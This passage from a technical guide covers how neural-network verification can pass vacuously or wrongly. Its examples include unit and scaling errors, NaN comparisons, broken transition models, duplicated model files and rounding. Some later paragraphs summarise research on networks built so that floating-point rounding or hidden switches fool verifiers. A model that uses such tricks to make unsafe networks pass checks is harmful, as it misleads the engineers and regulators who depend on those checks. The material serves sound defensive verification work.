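The distance of 55,947.691 feet scales to exactly 0.6 in the network's units. Somebody evidently chose that round number and converted it back to feet, which would explain the distance's apparent precision.

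Property 1 gives only one limit for each quantity, so the other limits must come from the valid range, V. The first input goes up to 0.6799, the fourth up to 0.5 and the fifth down to −0.5, while both angles run from −0.5 to 0.5. The assumptions must include V, because without it "at least 1,145" would allow any speed above that value. A tool can still check that every number the author typed lies inside the valid range, and that some input meets all the conditions together.

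None of these checks covers the output. If someone scaled the inputs but left the threshold at 1,500, only a score above 560,000 in the original units would violate the property. Almost any network would pass, even though the input region was correct.

The constants are easy to get slightly wrong. One version of CAISAR's ACAS Xu specification gives the mean distance as 19,791.0 instead of 19,791.091. This shifts every distance by about 3 cm, which hardly matters, but shape and type checks couldn't have caught a larger error either.

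The Vehicle tutorial contains a bigger discrepancy in its verification of property 3. This property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score, which is the winning one in ACAS Xu, when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It applies to own speeds of at least 980 ft/s. The tutorial calculates each divisor as the maximum minus the minimum and takes 0 as the minimum own speed, so it divides by 1,200. The network file and CAISAR's specification both divide by 1,100. The tutorial's query therefore covers scaled speeds from 0.275 to 0.458, which the network's constants convert to 952.5 to 1,154 ft/s. The query leaves out the fastest 46 ft/s that the property covers.

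The tutorial's run ended with a counterexample at an own speed of 980. But the network received 0.275, which its normalization constants convert to 952.5 ft/s, slower than property 3 covers. The counterexample therefore doesn't refute the published property, which may or may not hold for that network. The tutorial's comments also label the distance as metres, although the benchmark uses feet. Comments don't affect the solver, but a reviewer who relied on this one would think the query covered intruders 1,500 to 1,800 m away when it covers 457 to 549 m.

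Converting the ends of the valid range would have exposed the wrong divisor. The lowest and highest own speeds should become −0.5 and 0.5, but the tutorial's constants convert them to −0.54 and 0.46.

### The order of inputs and the meaning of outputs

ACAS Xu takes two speeds as adjacent inputs, and swapping them changes no shapes or types. Whether checking the valid range reveals the swap depends on the property. In property 1, the swap would require an own speed of at most 60, below the minimum of 100, so containment fails. (If V is only an assumption, no inputs are in scope and the property holds vacuously.) In property 3, the swap would exchange the limits of 980 and 960. Both are ordinary speeds for either aircraft, so the query would look normal but cover a slightly different region.

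Vehicle and CAISAR both let the author name each position once, for instance by defining "speed" as 3, and use the name after that. A reviewer can then compare one list with the network's documentation instead of checking dozens of bare indices. A mistake in that list affects every property in the file, which at least makes it more likely that one of them will give a strange result.

Outputs can also change meaning. MathWorks multiplies the outputs of its ACAS Xu networks by −1, so the advisory with the highest score is chosen instead of the one with the lowest. The original property 3 requires that, for certain approaching intruders, the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. If a MathWorks network wrongly chooses "clear of conflict" for one of these intruders, that score is the highest, so the property holds despite the error it was meant to rule out.

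For classifiers, a common version of this fault is a shift in the labels, where one program numbers ten classes from 0 and another numbers them from 1. A robustness query then requires a picture of a 3 to stay in the class for 4, and the original picture already violates it. This failure is hard to miss unless the team filters out misclassified images first. The filter would then drop almost the whole dataset and keep only the images whose wrong answer matches the shifted label. The result might be "all robust" on a handful of pictures.

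### Stating the property in its own units

These mistakes are less likely if the author never has to convert anything by hand. In Vehicle, the author writes the property in the original units and defines e and u as functions, and the compiler produces Ξ.

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that steers a car against a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the middle of the road, which may be up to 3.25 m to either side. It must return a change in velocity such that this change, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, is between −1.25 and 1.25. The embedding adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8, so both inputs run from 0.09375 to 0.90625 in the compiled queries. If x0 and x1 are the scaled current and previous readings and y is the output, the upper limit is broken when y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 is at least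 5.25. Someone who knew only the requirement would not recognise this inequality, but users don't have to read it because Vehicle translates counterexamples back into metres. Daggitt and colleagues also give a computer-checked proof that their translation into queries is sound.

CAISAR can instead put the normalisation into the network file it generates. The user still writes the property in feet, but the verifier examines an edited network. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) ran ten ACAS Xu properties both ways on four verifiers, including maraboupy, the Python interface to Marabou.

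| Verifier | Definite answers, scaled by hand | Definite answers, scaling inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 7 | 0 (every run crashed) |
| maraboupy | 8, one of them wrong | 4, all contradicted by nnenum |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 (the rest timed out) |
| nnenum | 10 | 7 (three runs crashed) |

The two versions are mathematically equivalent, so the differences come from the tools. Marabou doesn't support an operation that the edited file needs. CAISAR scales each input in a separate step, but verifiers work best on large blocks of numbers, and Alberti and colleagues blame this overhead for PyRAT's timeouts. They are less sure why maraboupy reported counterexamples to properties that have none. Rounding may be involved, because CAISAR writes its constants in double precision and the networks use single precision. The archive CAISAR (2025) published for repeating the experiment also applies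 temporary patches to maraboupy and nnenum.

The errors were in the safer direction, since no tool reported "holds" for a property that nnenum had refuted. But PyRAT gave only two answers out of ten with this method, so the method isn't yet a practical replacement for scaling the bounds. Vehicle avoids this problem by changing the query and sending the network to the solver unchanged.

### A drug-dosing controller

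Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, worked through all three lemmas of the argument for dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations and fails to cure at low ones. Their network chooses each dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The system property Ψ is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

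In their model, the concentration a dose produces is proportional to the dose and peaks at a time that depends only on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. The current concentration plus the peak from the new dose must stay within the limit, and this requirement is therefore linear in the network's output. Vehicle translates the requirement into queries for Marabou. A proof in Rocq, an interactive theorem prover, extends the result to any number of doses, provided each one has time to peak before the next.

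The specification reads like a clinical protocol. It covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre. Vehicle reads the means and standard deviations for scaling from files that the team saved from its training data. A doctor could check these ranges without knowing that the network never sees a temperature of 37. (The study shows that the method works and doesn't claim that the controller is any good: the training data were synthetic and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate the doses.)

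The specification declares one type for clinical values and another for scaled ones, but defines both as a list of five real numbers, so Vehicle's type checker treats them as the same type. The condition that contains the clinical ranges is labelled with the scaled type, and the checker accepts it. This is harmless because the properties apply a version of the network that scales its inputs first. If the properties had applied the raw network by mistake, the checker would have accepted that too, and the network would have treated 36.5 °C as 36.5 standard deviations above the average. This is the same kind of error as the braking query in kilometres, and a type checker that distinguished the two types would have rejected it.

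### Constants that change after verification

A proof about u∘f∘e applies only if the running system uses the same e. The braking property holds for speeds from 0.95 to 1 and distances up to 0.2, so at 47.5 to 50 m/s the vehicle brakes for any obstacle within 20 m. Suppose a later version of the vehicle has a sensor with a range of 50 m, and its software divides distances by 50 instead of 100. An obstacle 20 m away now reaches the network as 0.4. At 47.5 m/s, "brake" scores 0.55 and "continue" scores 0.9, so the vehicle drives on, even though the network, the query and the proof are unchanged.

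Vancomycert has the same weakness. Its scaling files count as datasets, so Vehicle would detect if someone edited them after verification. It wouldn't detect a hospital program that read different files or recorded temperatures in Fahrenheit. The specification checks its other constants. For example, it checks that the absorption and elimination rates differ, since the formula divides by their difference. It has no such check for the standard deviations, which it also divides by.

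The obvious precaution is to have the specification and the deployed software read their constants from one file. Where that isn't possible, an engineer can feed known measurements into the deployed software, record the vector that reaches the network, and compare it with the output of the specification's e. If both scale each input separately and linearly, two measurements that differ in every input are enough, because two points determine a straight line. Putting the scaling inside the network file that the vehicle or hospital runs, as CAISAR does for verification, would also keep the constants consistent, but it wouldn't detect a measurement supplied in feet instead of metres.

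### Images

For an image classifier, V is usually the condition that every pixel is between 0 and 1. Almost every array that satisfies this condition looks like noise. A photograph that is upside down or has its red and blue channels swapped also satisfies it. The containment check therefore catches an image on a scale from 0 to 255 and little else. A stricter V would need the missing formula for the images that a network receives in use. Daggitt and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Vehicle's approach doesn't readily apply to vision or language.

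The size of the permitted change, ε, is in the same units as the input. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 lets each pixel move by eight grey levels. If the network takes pixels from 0 to 255, the same ε is about 0.03 of one grey level. A camera records whole levels, so the original is the only image in the region that a camera could produce. Nearly any network would pass verification, and every input would still be in the valid range.

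When there is no definition to check against, the best substitute is to run labelled images through the specification's own e and u and compare the accuracy with that reported from training. A shifted label or a missing normalisation step will usually lower the accuracy sharply, but a wrong ε won't change it, because ε isn't used to classify the original images.

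## Models that are ill-formed, or are not the model in use

A specification with correct bounds, units and outputs can still get an empty pass if the model file is faulty. Suppose the brake score y0 in the braking network is ReLU(x1 − x0 + b), and a failed training run has left b as NaN instead of 0. Any sum that includes NaN is NaN, so y0 is NaN for every input. Under IEEE 754, the floating-point standard that nearly all processors follow, every ordered comparison with NaN is false. No input can therefore satisfy y0 ≤ y1, so the solver correctly returns UNSAT and the tool reports that the vehicle brakes.

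But y0 > y1 is also false for every input, so a program that tested the property directly would find that it fails everywhere. The two results disagree because y0 ≤ y1 is no longer the negation of y0 > y1. An ordinary number is always less than, equal to or greater than another, so the negation of "greater" is "less or equal". IEEE 754 adds a fourth relation, "unordered", for pairs that include NaN, which makes the negation "less, equal or unordered". The query omits the "unordered" case.

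The vehicle's behaviour depends on how the programmer coded the choice between the two actions. A vehicle programmed to brake if y0 > y1 and otherwise continue will never brake, while one programmed to continue if y1 > y0 and otherwise brake will never move.

### Writing the negation in full

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the author of a query has to turn "greater" into "less or equal" by hand, because the language that Roy and colleagues define has "and", "or" and six comparisons but no "not". One of the six is "not equal", and this offers a way round the problem. NaN is the only value that is not equal to itself, so the full negation of y0 > y1 is:

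```
(assert (or (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1])
            (!= Y[0,0] Y[0,0])
            (!= Y[0,1] Y[0,1])))
```

The model format defines how comparisons work, so this query should return SAT for the damaged network if its outputs are declared as float32. A solver that uses real arithmetic would treat the last two comparisons as false, because every real number equals itself, so the extra lines would have no effect.

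So far, the example has assumed that ReLU passes NaN on. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested general-purpose program verifiers on neural networks written in C. They define ReLU in two ways, as "0 if x < 0, x otherwise" and as max(0, x). The definitions agree for every number but can differ for NaN. The table shows the damaged network under three possible versions of ReLU, which are not based on the known behaviour of particular verifiers.

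| Version of ReLU | Brake score | Verdict on y0 ≤ y1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 if the input is below 0, otherwise the input | NaN | holds |
| C's fmaxf function, which ignores a NaN if the other value is a number | 0 | violated |
| Solver constraints: either input > 0 and output = input, or input ≤ 0 and output = 0 | none, since NaN fits neither case | holds |

A tool based on interval propagation would get NaN as the lower bound of y0 − y1. If the tool reports "holds" only when this bound is above 0, it returns "unknown". If it instead reports "holds" unless the bound is 0 or less, the damaged network passes.

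A number that grows too large for its format becomes infinity, which is easier to handle than NaN because it compares normally with other values. It can still cause errors because infinity minus infinity is NaN. If both of the braking network's scores overflow to infinity, y0 ≤ y1 is true and the tool reports a violation. If the tool checks whether y0 − y1 ≤ 0 instead, the difference is NaN, the comparison is false, and the tool wrongly reports that the property holds.

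One of Manino and colleagues' test programs shows how a direct test behaves. The function SoftSign divides x by |x| + 1, and the property is that a larger input never gives a smaller output. The program excludes NaN and infinity before it tests this. Without that exclusion, an input of infinity would give infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, and the assertion "softsign(x2) ≥ softsign(x1)" would fail. A search for inputs where softsign(x2) < softsign(x1) would find nothing wrong at infinity. Excluding these values is reasonable if the program never receives them, but it is part of the input condition, so a pass doesn't cover them. (The property fails anyway, because of rounding. SoftSign gives 0.9375 for 15 and very slightly less for a number just above 15.)

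Number formats also differ in which operations give NaN. In IEEE 754, 1 divided by 0 is infinity, but in the IEEE's P3109 formats for machine learning, dividing anything by 0 gives NaN, according to *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (2026). If the "continue" score came from dividing 1 by 0, then y0 ≤ y1 would be true in IEEE 754 and the property would be violated. In a P3109 format, no counterexample would exist if comparisons with NaN are also false there. Moving a network to a smaller number format could therefore change the result from "violated" to "holds".

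### Finding undefined values

The simplest check is to scan the weights for NaN and infinity, which takes one pass through the file and would catch the bad bias. It misses networks whose weights are all finite but whose operations can produce undefined values. The drug-dosing controller in the previous section, for example, divides by standard deviations, one of which could be 0. Running the network on a few inputs can also miss these operations, because they may fail only on inputs that nobody tried.

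Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, look for such operations with interval propagation. Each operation has an invalid range, which for a logarithm is everything below the smallest positive number in the format. Their tool computes the range of values that can reach each operation and flags the operation if the two ranges overlap. In their example, two inputs, their weights and the biases all lie between −10 and 10. Each product of an input and a weight is then between −100 and 100, so the sum of two products and a bias is between −210 and 210. Softmax turns these sums into probabilities between 0 and 1, and the tool flags the logarithm that follows because its input may be 0.

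Interval bounds can be too wide, so a flag may be a false alarm. To check, the tool searches for specific values that trigger the fault. In the example, it finds weights of 5 and −5 and an input of (10, −10). The softmax probabilities then round to 1 and 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Li and colleagues tested the method on 63 real network designs with 79 known defects and found a triggering case for every defect. They analyse designs before training, so they allow for any plausible weights. A finished network has fixed weights, which narrows the ranges and makes false alarms rarer.

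The same calculation can rule out overflow. No value becomes infinite if every intermediate value stays well below the format's largest number, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for float32 but only 65,504 for float16. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) derives conditions of this kind for networks made of ordinary layers, because the usual rounding-error formulas apply only if nothing overflows.

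Repairing a fault can affect what a proof covers. Of the 13 developer fixes for numerical defects that Li and colleagues examined, 12 amounted to restricting a value to a safe interval. If the network itself clips the value, it handles every input, and the clipped version is the one to verify. If the safe interval instead becomes part of P, the proof does not cover the dangerous inputs, and the vehicle may still encounter them.

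### Transition models learned from logs

Undefined values can also make a transition model look safe. Suppose a network predicts a vehicle's next distance from an obstacle, and a collision means a distance of 0 or less. If one prediction is NaN, every later prediction is also NaN, because each is computed from the one before. The test for a distance of 0 or less is false for NaN, so it detects no collision from that step on.

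Other transition models are lists of states and the transitions between them. A run starts in an initial state and follows the transitions, and "always safe" means that no run reaches an unsafe state. A model with no initial state has no runs, so it is always safe and also satisfies the claim that every run ends in a collision.

For example, an engineer might build a model of the braking vehicle from driving logs, with four states ("far", "near", "stopped" and "collision") and every run starting in "far". A program that reads the logs could leave several kinds of gap in the model, and the property "never reaches collision" would hold with each of them.

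| Gap | Cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No initial state | The logs call the first state "start", but the program looks for "far" | Count the initial states |
| No "collision" state | The logs contain no collisions, so the program never creates the state | Require every state that the property names to exist |
| Nothing follows "near" | Recording stopped too early | List the states with no outgoing transitions |
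| "Near" never leads to "collision" | The logs happen to miss this outcome | Compare the transitions with what could physically happen |

Some tools repair a state that has no outgoing transitions. The model checker PRISM, for instance, can add a transition from the state back to itself. The vehicle then stays in "near" forever, so "never reaches collision" still holds but "eventually stops" fails. That failure should make someone look at the data. If a tool made no repair and counted only runs that continue forever, this model would have no such runs, and both properties would hold vacuously.

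The missing transition from "near" to "collision" is harder to detect because the model is otherwise well-formed. If one approach in 100 ends in a collision, a log of 100 approaches contains no collisions about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A model learned from such a log has no route to a collision, so it can be proved safe only because the log was too small to reliably include one.

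Programs that build these models sometimes remove rare transitions to keep the model small. Suppose "near" leads to "stopped" with probability 0.98 and to "collision" with probability 0.02. Removing the transition to "collision" leaves a total of 0.98, so a check that each state's outgoing probabilities sum to 1 detects the loss. But if the program then rescales the remaining probability to 1, the check passes even though the transition is missing. The check therefore has to run before any rescaling.

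### Ranges that no distribution fits

A log of 100 approaches without a collision is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Recording the collision transition with a probability between 0 and 0.03 therefore reflects the evidence better than leaving it out. Interval models give every transition such a range. The property must then hold for every distribution that fits the ranges, meaning every choice of probabilities within them that sums to 1.

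This creates another opportunity for an empty pass, because there may be no such distribution. One exists exactly when each lower bound is at most its upper bound and

sum of lower bounds ≤ 1 ≤ sum of upper bounds.

If the lower bounds sum to more than 1 or the upper bounds sum to less than 1, no choice of probabilities within the bounds can sum to 1. Otherwise, as every probability rises gradually from its lower bound to its upper bound, the total goes from at most 1 to at least 1, so at some point it equals 1.

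Suppose the probability of moving from "near" to "stopped" must lie in [0.6, 0.7] and the probability of moving from "near" to "collision" must lie in [0.5, 0.6]. The lower bounds sum to 1.1, so no distribution satisfies both. The statement "for every distribution in the set, the probability of a collision is at most 1%" is then true because the set is empty, even though the second range requires that probability to be at least 50%.

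A program might not return this verdict, because it calculates with the ranges instead of working from the empty set. To find the highest possible collision probability, a common method starts with the lower bounds and gives the remaining probability to the worst outcome first. Here the remainder is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. If the program doesn't check for a negative remainder, it adds −0.1 to the collision's lower bound of 0.5 and returns 0.4, which is outside the original range. It would correctly reject a limit of 1% but wrongly accept a limit of 45%.

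Ranges that come from one set of counts cannot conflict in this way if each contains the frequency observed in the data, because those frequencies sum to 1 and so form a distribution that fits every range. Conflicts arise when someone combines sources, such as a stopping rate from dry roads and a collision rate from wet ones. When the upper bounds sum to less than 1, as with [0.2, 0.4] and [0.3, 0.5], the model is more likely to be missing an outcome.

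Every state needs this check, including those that no run reaches. A complete model needs a distribution for each state, so if the ranges conflict in even one state, no complete model fits, and any claim about "every model that fits" is vacuously true. The check takes only two sums for each state, or for each action in each state if the model has a choice of actions. It should allow for rounding, because three equally likely outcomes, each stored as exactly 0.333, sum to 0.999.

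### Two names for one file

A model can be well-formed and still be the wrong one. This error is easiest to miss when a property compares two models. Engineers often compress a network, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and want to prove that the compressed version behaves like the original. The query gives both networks the same input and checks whether their scores can differ by more than some tolerance.

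Suppose crude compression changes the 0.5 in the braking network's "continue" score to 0.6. At a distance of 0.15 and a speed of 0.85, "brake" scores 0.7 in both versions, but "continue" rises from 0.65 to 0.75, so the compressed network outputs "continue" where the original outputs "brake". With a tolerance of 0.05, the correct result is "violated". But if a script passes the original file to the solver under both names, the difference is always 0 and the property holds, regardless of what the compressed network outputs.

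VNN-LIB 2.0 can require two names to refer to the same file, using the equal-to line, but it can't require them to refer to different files. Under Roy and colleagues' rules, a declaration with no stated relation accepts any model of the right type. Isomorphic-to doesn't rule out identical files, since a network has the same structure as itself. The script that runs the solver therefore has to compare the files and stop if they are identical.

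The files for an original network and its compressed version may differ only in a comment or a date, so a useful check is to look for an input on which the networks give different scores. Compression nearly always changes some score slightly, and testing a few random inputs is usually enough to find a difference. If the scores are exactly the same on thousands of inputs, the "compressed" file probably contains a copy of the original network.

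A compressed network can also pass an equivalence check because it is broken. If a score overflows in a 16-bit format and later becomes NaN, its difference from the original network's score is also NaN, which is never greater than the tolerance. The query therefore finds no counterexample, and the tool reports that the two networks agree.

### Edited graphs

Even when a query concerns a single network, the solver may receive an edited copy of it. For instance, CAISAR can add the normalisation to the network's graph. Roy and colleagues object to merging several networks into one ONNX file, partly because nobody deploys the merged file.

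A project on detecting wildfires from aircraft shows why teams edit networks and what they then need to check. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified a network that the defence company Elbit Systems already uses for this task. The network compares the current infrared image of a place with an earlier one without a fire, and scores how likely the current image is to show a fire. One property requires that a brightened fire never scores lower than it did at its original brightness.

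Solvers accept limits on each pixel more easily than a rule for brightening part of an image. The team therefore added a layer in front of the network that takes a number s, between 1 and 2, and produces the background image plus s times the fire pattern. Each of the 2,011 pairs of background and fire needed its own edited network, with the score at s = 1 calculated in advance. The solver proved the property for 1,134 pairs and found counterexamples for the other 877.

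The many counterexamples show that the test can fail, but individual pairs could still pass for the wrong reason. If a loading error turned a fire pattern into zeros, every value of s would produce the same image and the score could not fall. If the score at s = 1 came from an older version of the detector that gave lower scores, the current version could pass even though its score falls as the fire grows brighter. Nothing suggests that either happened, but an engineer can check for both by building the images for s = 1 and s = 2 separately, confirming that they differ, and checking that the deployed detector gives them the same scores as the edited network.

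A second property concerned blur, which varies between sensors. The manufacturer's formula for the blur contains operations that verifiers don't support, so the team trained another network to imitate the formula and attached that network to the detector. Of 2,011 queries, 548 returned "holds", 212 gave counterexamples and 1,251 timed out. The "holds" results apply to fires as rendered by the imitation network. Its errors on training and validation data were smaller than the sensor's noise, which is good evidence that it is accurate but does not bound the error for every setting in the query. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the imitation network as well.

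### Hashes

The usual way to check that two files are identical is to compare their hashes. Vehicle's validation command does this for networks and datasets. In older documentation, the stored record is called a "proof cache" and holds the specification text, the verdict, the parameter values and each file's location along with the hashes. In newer documentation, it is called a "verification cache" and also includes a hash of the specification file.

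A hash identifies a file only as it was when the hash was computed. Vehicle warns that its "verify" command loads the network from disk repeatedly and doesn't detect changes to the file while it runs. A property could therefore pass even if no version of the network satisfies it. Suppose the three-action network must score "brake" above both "continue" and "swerve", which Vehicle would split into separate queries. The old version satisfies only the first requirement, and a retrained version satisfies only the second. If the new file replaces the old one between the two queries, both return UNSAT and the property passes.

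Recomputing the hash afterwards would reveal the change, provided the stored hash was computed from the old file. It is simpler to copy the model to a folder that nothing else can write to and verify the copy.

Someone also has to compare the recorded hash with the file on the vehicle. Vehicle's validation command looks for each file where it was during verification, so it may confirm only that the copy on an engineer's laptop hasn't changed. Moving or renaming a file also makes the command fail, but this is a harmless false alarm. ONNX allows large weights to be stored in separate files, which need their own hashes because replacing them doesn't change the main file.

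### Comparing outputs before and after conversion

Often the hashes of the verified and deployed files cannot match, because the vehicle runs a version of the network that a program has converted for its processor. Conversion can introduce errors, partly because ONNX keeps changing. According to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023), ONNX had by then reached its 18th set of operators, after 149 additions and 217 updates to existing operators. A converter that applies the wrong version of an operator's definition can produce a valid file that computes a different function from the original network.

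The standard test is to run the trained and converted versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, work out how large a difference is acceptable for aircraft systems. Suppose a network's predictions must be within 0.1 of the correct values on a test set, and the trained version's largest error is 0.07. If the converted version's predictions never differ from the trained version's by more than 0.03, they are also within 0.1 of the correct values. Valot and colleagues derive similar allowances for other measures of accuracy.

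The same reasoning applies to a proof that the braking network scores "brake" above "continue" by at least 0.05 for speeds from 0.95 to 1 and distances up to 0.2. If conversion changes each score by less than 0.025, "brake" still scores higher throughout that box. However, the comparison covers only the inputs that someone ran, and the networks could differ more elsewhere in the box, so the comparison supports the claim that the proof carries over but doesn't prove it. The test should also require each difference to be at most the tolerance instead of looking for differences above it, because a NaN output fails the first check but passes the second.

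Two versions can agree more closely if their shared description specifies the calculation in more detail, but adding detail takes more work. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. The first is ordinary mathematical notation. The second adds the number formats and the treatment of overflow, such as whether adding 1 to 127 in a signed 8-bit integer gives 127. The third also fixes the order of every addition and multiplication, and the fourth assigns each operation to particular hardware, so that the outputs match exactly.

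### Rounding is a separate problem

The verified network can behave differently from the deployed one even when the file is identical, because a solver may calculate exactly while the deployed system rounds. A "holds" verdict can therefore give false assurance, but it is not vacuous, because it still depends on the network's computed behaviour in the region that the specification covers.

Adding one constant to the braking network shows how large the effect can be. Let d = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and let the "continue" score be ReLU(x0 + 0.5 + 1 − d). In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the network is unchanged and brakes correctly at speeds of 0.95 and above. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so evaluating d from left to right gives 0. The "continue" score is then at least 1.5 and the "brake" score at most 1, so the vehicle never brakes.

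Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used this kind of cancellation against the verifier MIPVerify. They built small networks that had counterexamples, but rounding inside the verifier hid them. MIPVerify reported all the simplest networks as safe with each of three underlying solvers. (Their problem definition also requires a non-empty input region.) Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, pointed out that if a team uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source, that source could design the network to exploit rounding.

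Some later verifiers control their own rounding, but this doesn't solve the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between bounding a network's exact output and bounding the output that a real system computes. The computed output depends on the number format and on the order of additions, which can vary with the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together. They added hidden switches to a digit classifier that detect such differences in computation. With a switch that detects precision, the classifier was 98.11% accurate in one format and 0.11% in the other.

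Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration caught the easiest switch based on the order of additions, but none caught the hardest one or the precision switch. The hardest order-based switch never activated in the eight computing environments they tried, so for now it shows a gap in the guarantee rather than a working attack. They also prove that if a system always adds in one known order, interval propagation that follows the same order and rounding rules bounds the system's actual output.

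These networks were built to deceive, and ordinary ones seem less vulnerable. One type of robustness certifier bounds how fast a network's scores can change and multiplies that bound by the permitted change in the input. Rounding inside the certifier can make the result wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that computed a rate of 0 for a network with tiny weights, which would make any positive margin look safe against an input change of any size. The paper's verified certifier uses exact fractions and gives a small but positive rate.

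Murray then tested that verified certifier on networks that run in float32. For three normally trained image classifiers, at the usual sizes of permitted change, a search found no certified test image with a counterexample. Murray next added a bias of a million to each unit in one layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy barely changed, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images and may have missed others. Rounding is therefore a smaller worry for a network that a team trained itself than for one from a stranger.

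The "real" type in VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a solver ignore rounding, and it at least makes that choice visible to anyone who reads the query. Real numbers don't include NaN or infinity, so a query of this type can't test for undefined values, and a separate check has to rule them out. Declaring float32 instead requires the solver to respect that format, but it doesn't fix the order of additions. As Manino and colleagues point out, ONNX files don't contain enough implementation detail to settle questions like this, so the engineer has to get it from the software and hardware that run the network.

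## Testing whether a pass depends on the model

Most of the checks so far look for one particular fault, such as a NaN weight or a model file used twice, so somebody has to think of the fault first. An engineer can also test a "holds" verdict by changing one part of the problem and running the solver again. If the solver still returns "holds" after a change that should have made the property fail, something is wrong, even if nobody yet knows what.

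For comparison, the braking network's pass is sound. The result is UNSAT because the vehicle does brake at distances up to 0.2 and speeds from 0.95 to 1.

### Removing the goal

Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its specifications, called rules, state requirements on the inputs and end with an assertion. According to Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the tool's vacuity check appends "assert false" to the rule. No run can satisfy this assertion, so the tool should report a violation. If the rule still passes, no run reaches the assertion.

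Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives an example of a vacuous rule, which requires both x > 2 and x < 1, then asserts that f(x) equals 2. No x meets both requirements, so the rule passes regardless of what f computes.

Another of its examples is harder to spot. The rule makes a deposit, then a transfer, and asserts that the recipient ends up with a positive balance. Both steps use the same record of the call's circumstances, including the amount of money sent with the call. The deposit fails if that amount is zero and the transfer fails if it isn't, so no run gets through both. The conflict comes from the contract, not from the rule's own requirements, so the check has to run with the contract included.

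In a network query, replacing Q with false means deleting the assertion about the outputs. If P concerns only inputs, the solver then only has to find an input that satisfies P, and it should return SAT. If P involves outputs, the query must also include the network. For the property that applied only to margins above 2, the solver returns UNSAT because the braking network doesn't produce such a margin for any input.

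In a proof assistant, the test takes a different form because it starts with a finished proof. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language models translate formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a standard reference work, into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The pipeline replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque symbol, which has no known properties, and checks whether the old proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion. The most likely cause is that the hypotheses contradict each other, since anything can be proved from a contradiction.

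Formula 7.13.5 in the DLMF is such a case. It describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral in the first quadrant of the complex plane. The DLMF lists these zeros in order of increasing distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed a sequence that contains all of them with increasing real parts.

No such sequence exists. The imaginary parts of its zeros would approach 0. By the function's symmetry, exchanging the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero, so the function would also have zeros with real parts approaching 0. Some of these would have a smaller real part than the first zero in the sequence, which is supposed to have the smallest.

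Two checks by language models had accepted the statement. In one, a model compared the Lean code with the source. In the other, called back-translation, one model translated the Lean code into English and a second compared the English with the source. Every other method in the study's comparison also accepted the statement, and the proof compiled. Only the opaque conclusion exposed the fault. But this isn't independent evidence that the test works, because a review of the proof had already found the contradiction, which is why Mei and Douglas added the test.

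The test also checks only the proof it receives. If the hypotheses are contradictory but the proof doesn't use the contradiction, the proof stops compiling when the conclusion changes, so the test misses the contradiction. A solver that searches for a new proof doesn't have this weakness.

False alarms are common with these checks. Mei and Douglas also flag theorems that a routine one-step proof can settle, and many of those theorems are good. Their vacuity checks raised 39 flags on three collections of theorems from other projects, and expert review found that 21 were false alarms. Certora runs its vacuity check in the basic mode and keeps some of its more speculative checks, such as one for needlessly complicated assertions, for an advanced mode. It recommends starting with the basic mode because the advanced mode flags some correct rules.

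### Letting the outputs vary freely

An engineer can also remove the network and keep the goal. The solver then receives only the assertions in the query file and can assign any numbers to y0 and y1. For the sound braking pass, it returns SAT immediately, for instance with y0 = 0 and y1 = 1. If the solver returns UNSAT for another query, no outputs could violate the property on any input in scope. Every network would pass, so the original verdict did not depend on the model.

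This test detects an empty input region. It also detects the tautology "y0 > y1 or y0 ≤ y1", which removing the goal does not detect. The negation of that tautology requires both y0 ≤ y1 and y0 > y1, which no two numbers satisfy.

Shashank (2026) applies the same idea to hardware in *FCP*. The Formal Context Protocol (FCP) checks designs and code written by language models against the request that prompted them. For each property, it builds a model that allows every possible sequence of inputs and outputs, then tries to prove the property on that model. If the proof succeeds, the property doesn't rule out any behavior.

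Certora's tautology check removes the input requirements but takes the contract's functions into account. If a function squares its input, the assertion that the result is never negative counts as a tautology. Unlike the free-output test, a version of this check for networks would wrongly flag the always-braking network, which does what the property requires.

Without the network, the query is small. If its assertions are linear, the solver needs to solve one linear program for each combination of "or" alternatives, even when the network has millions of weights.

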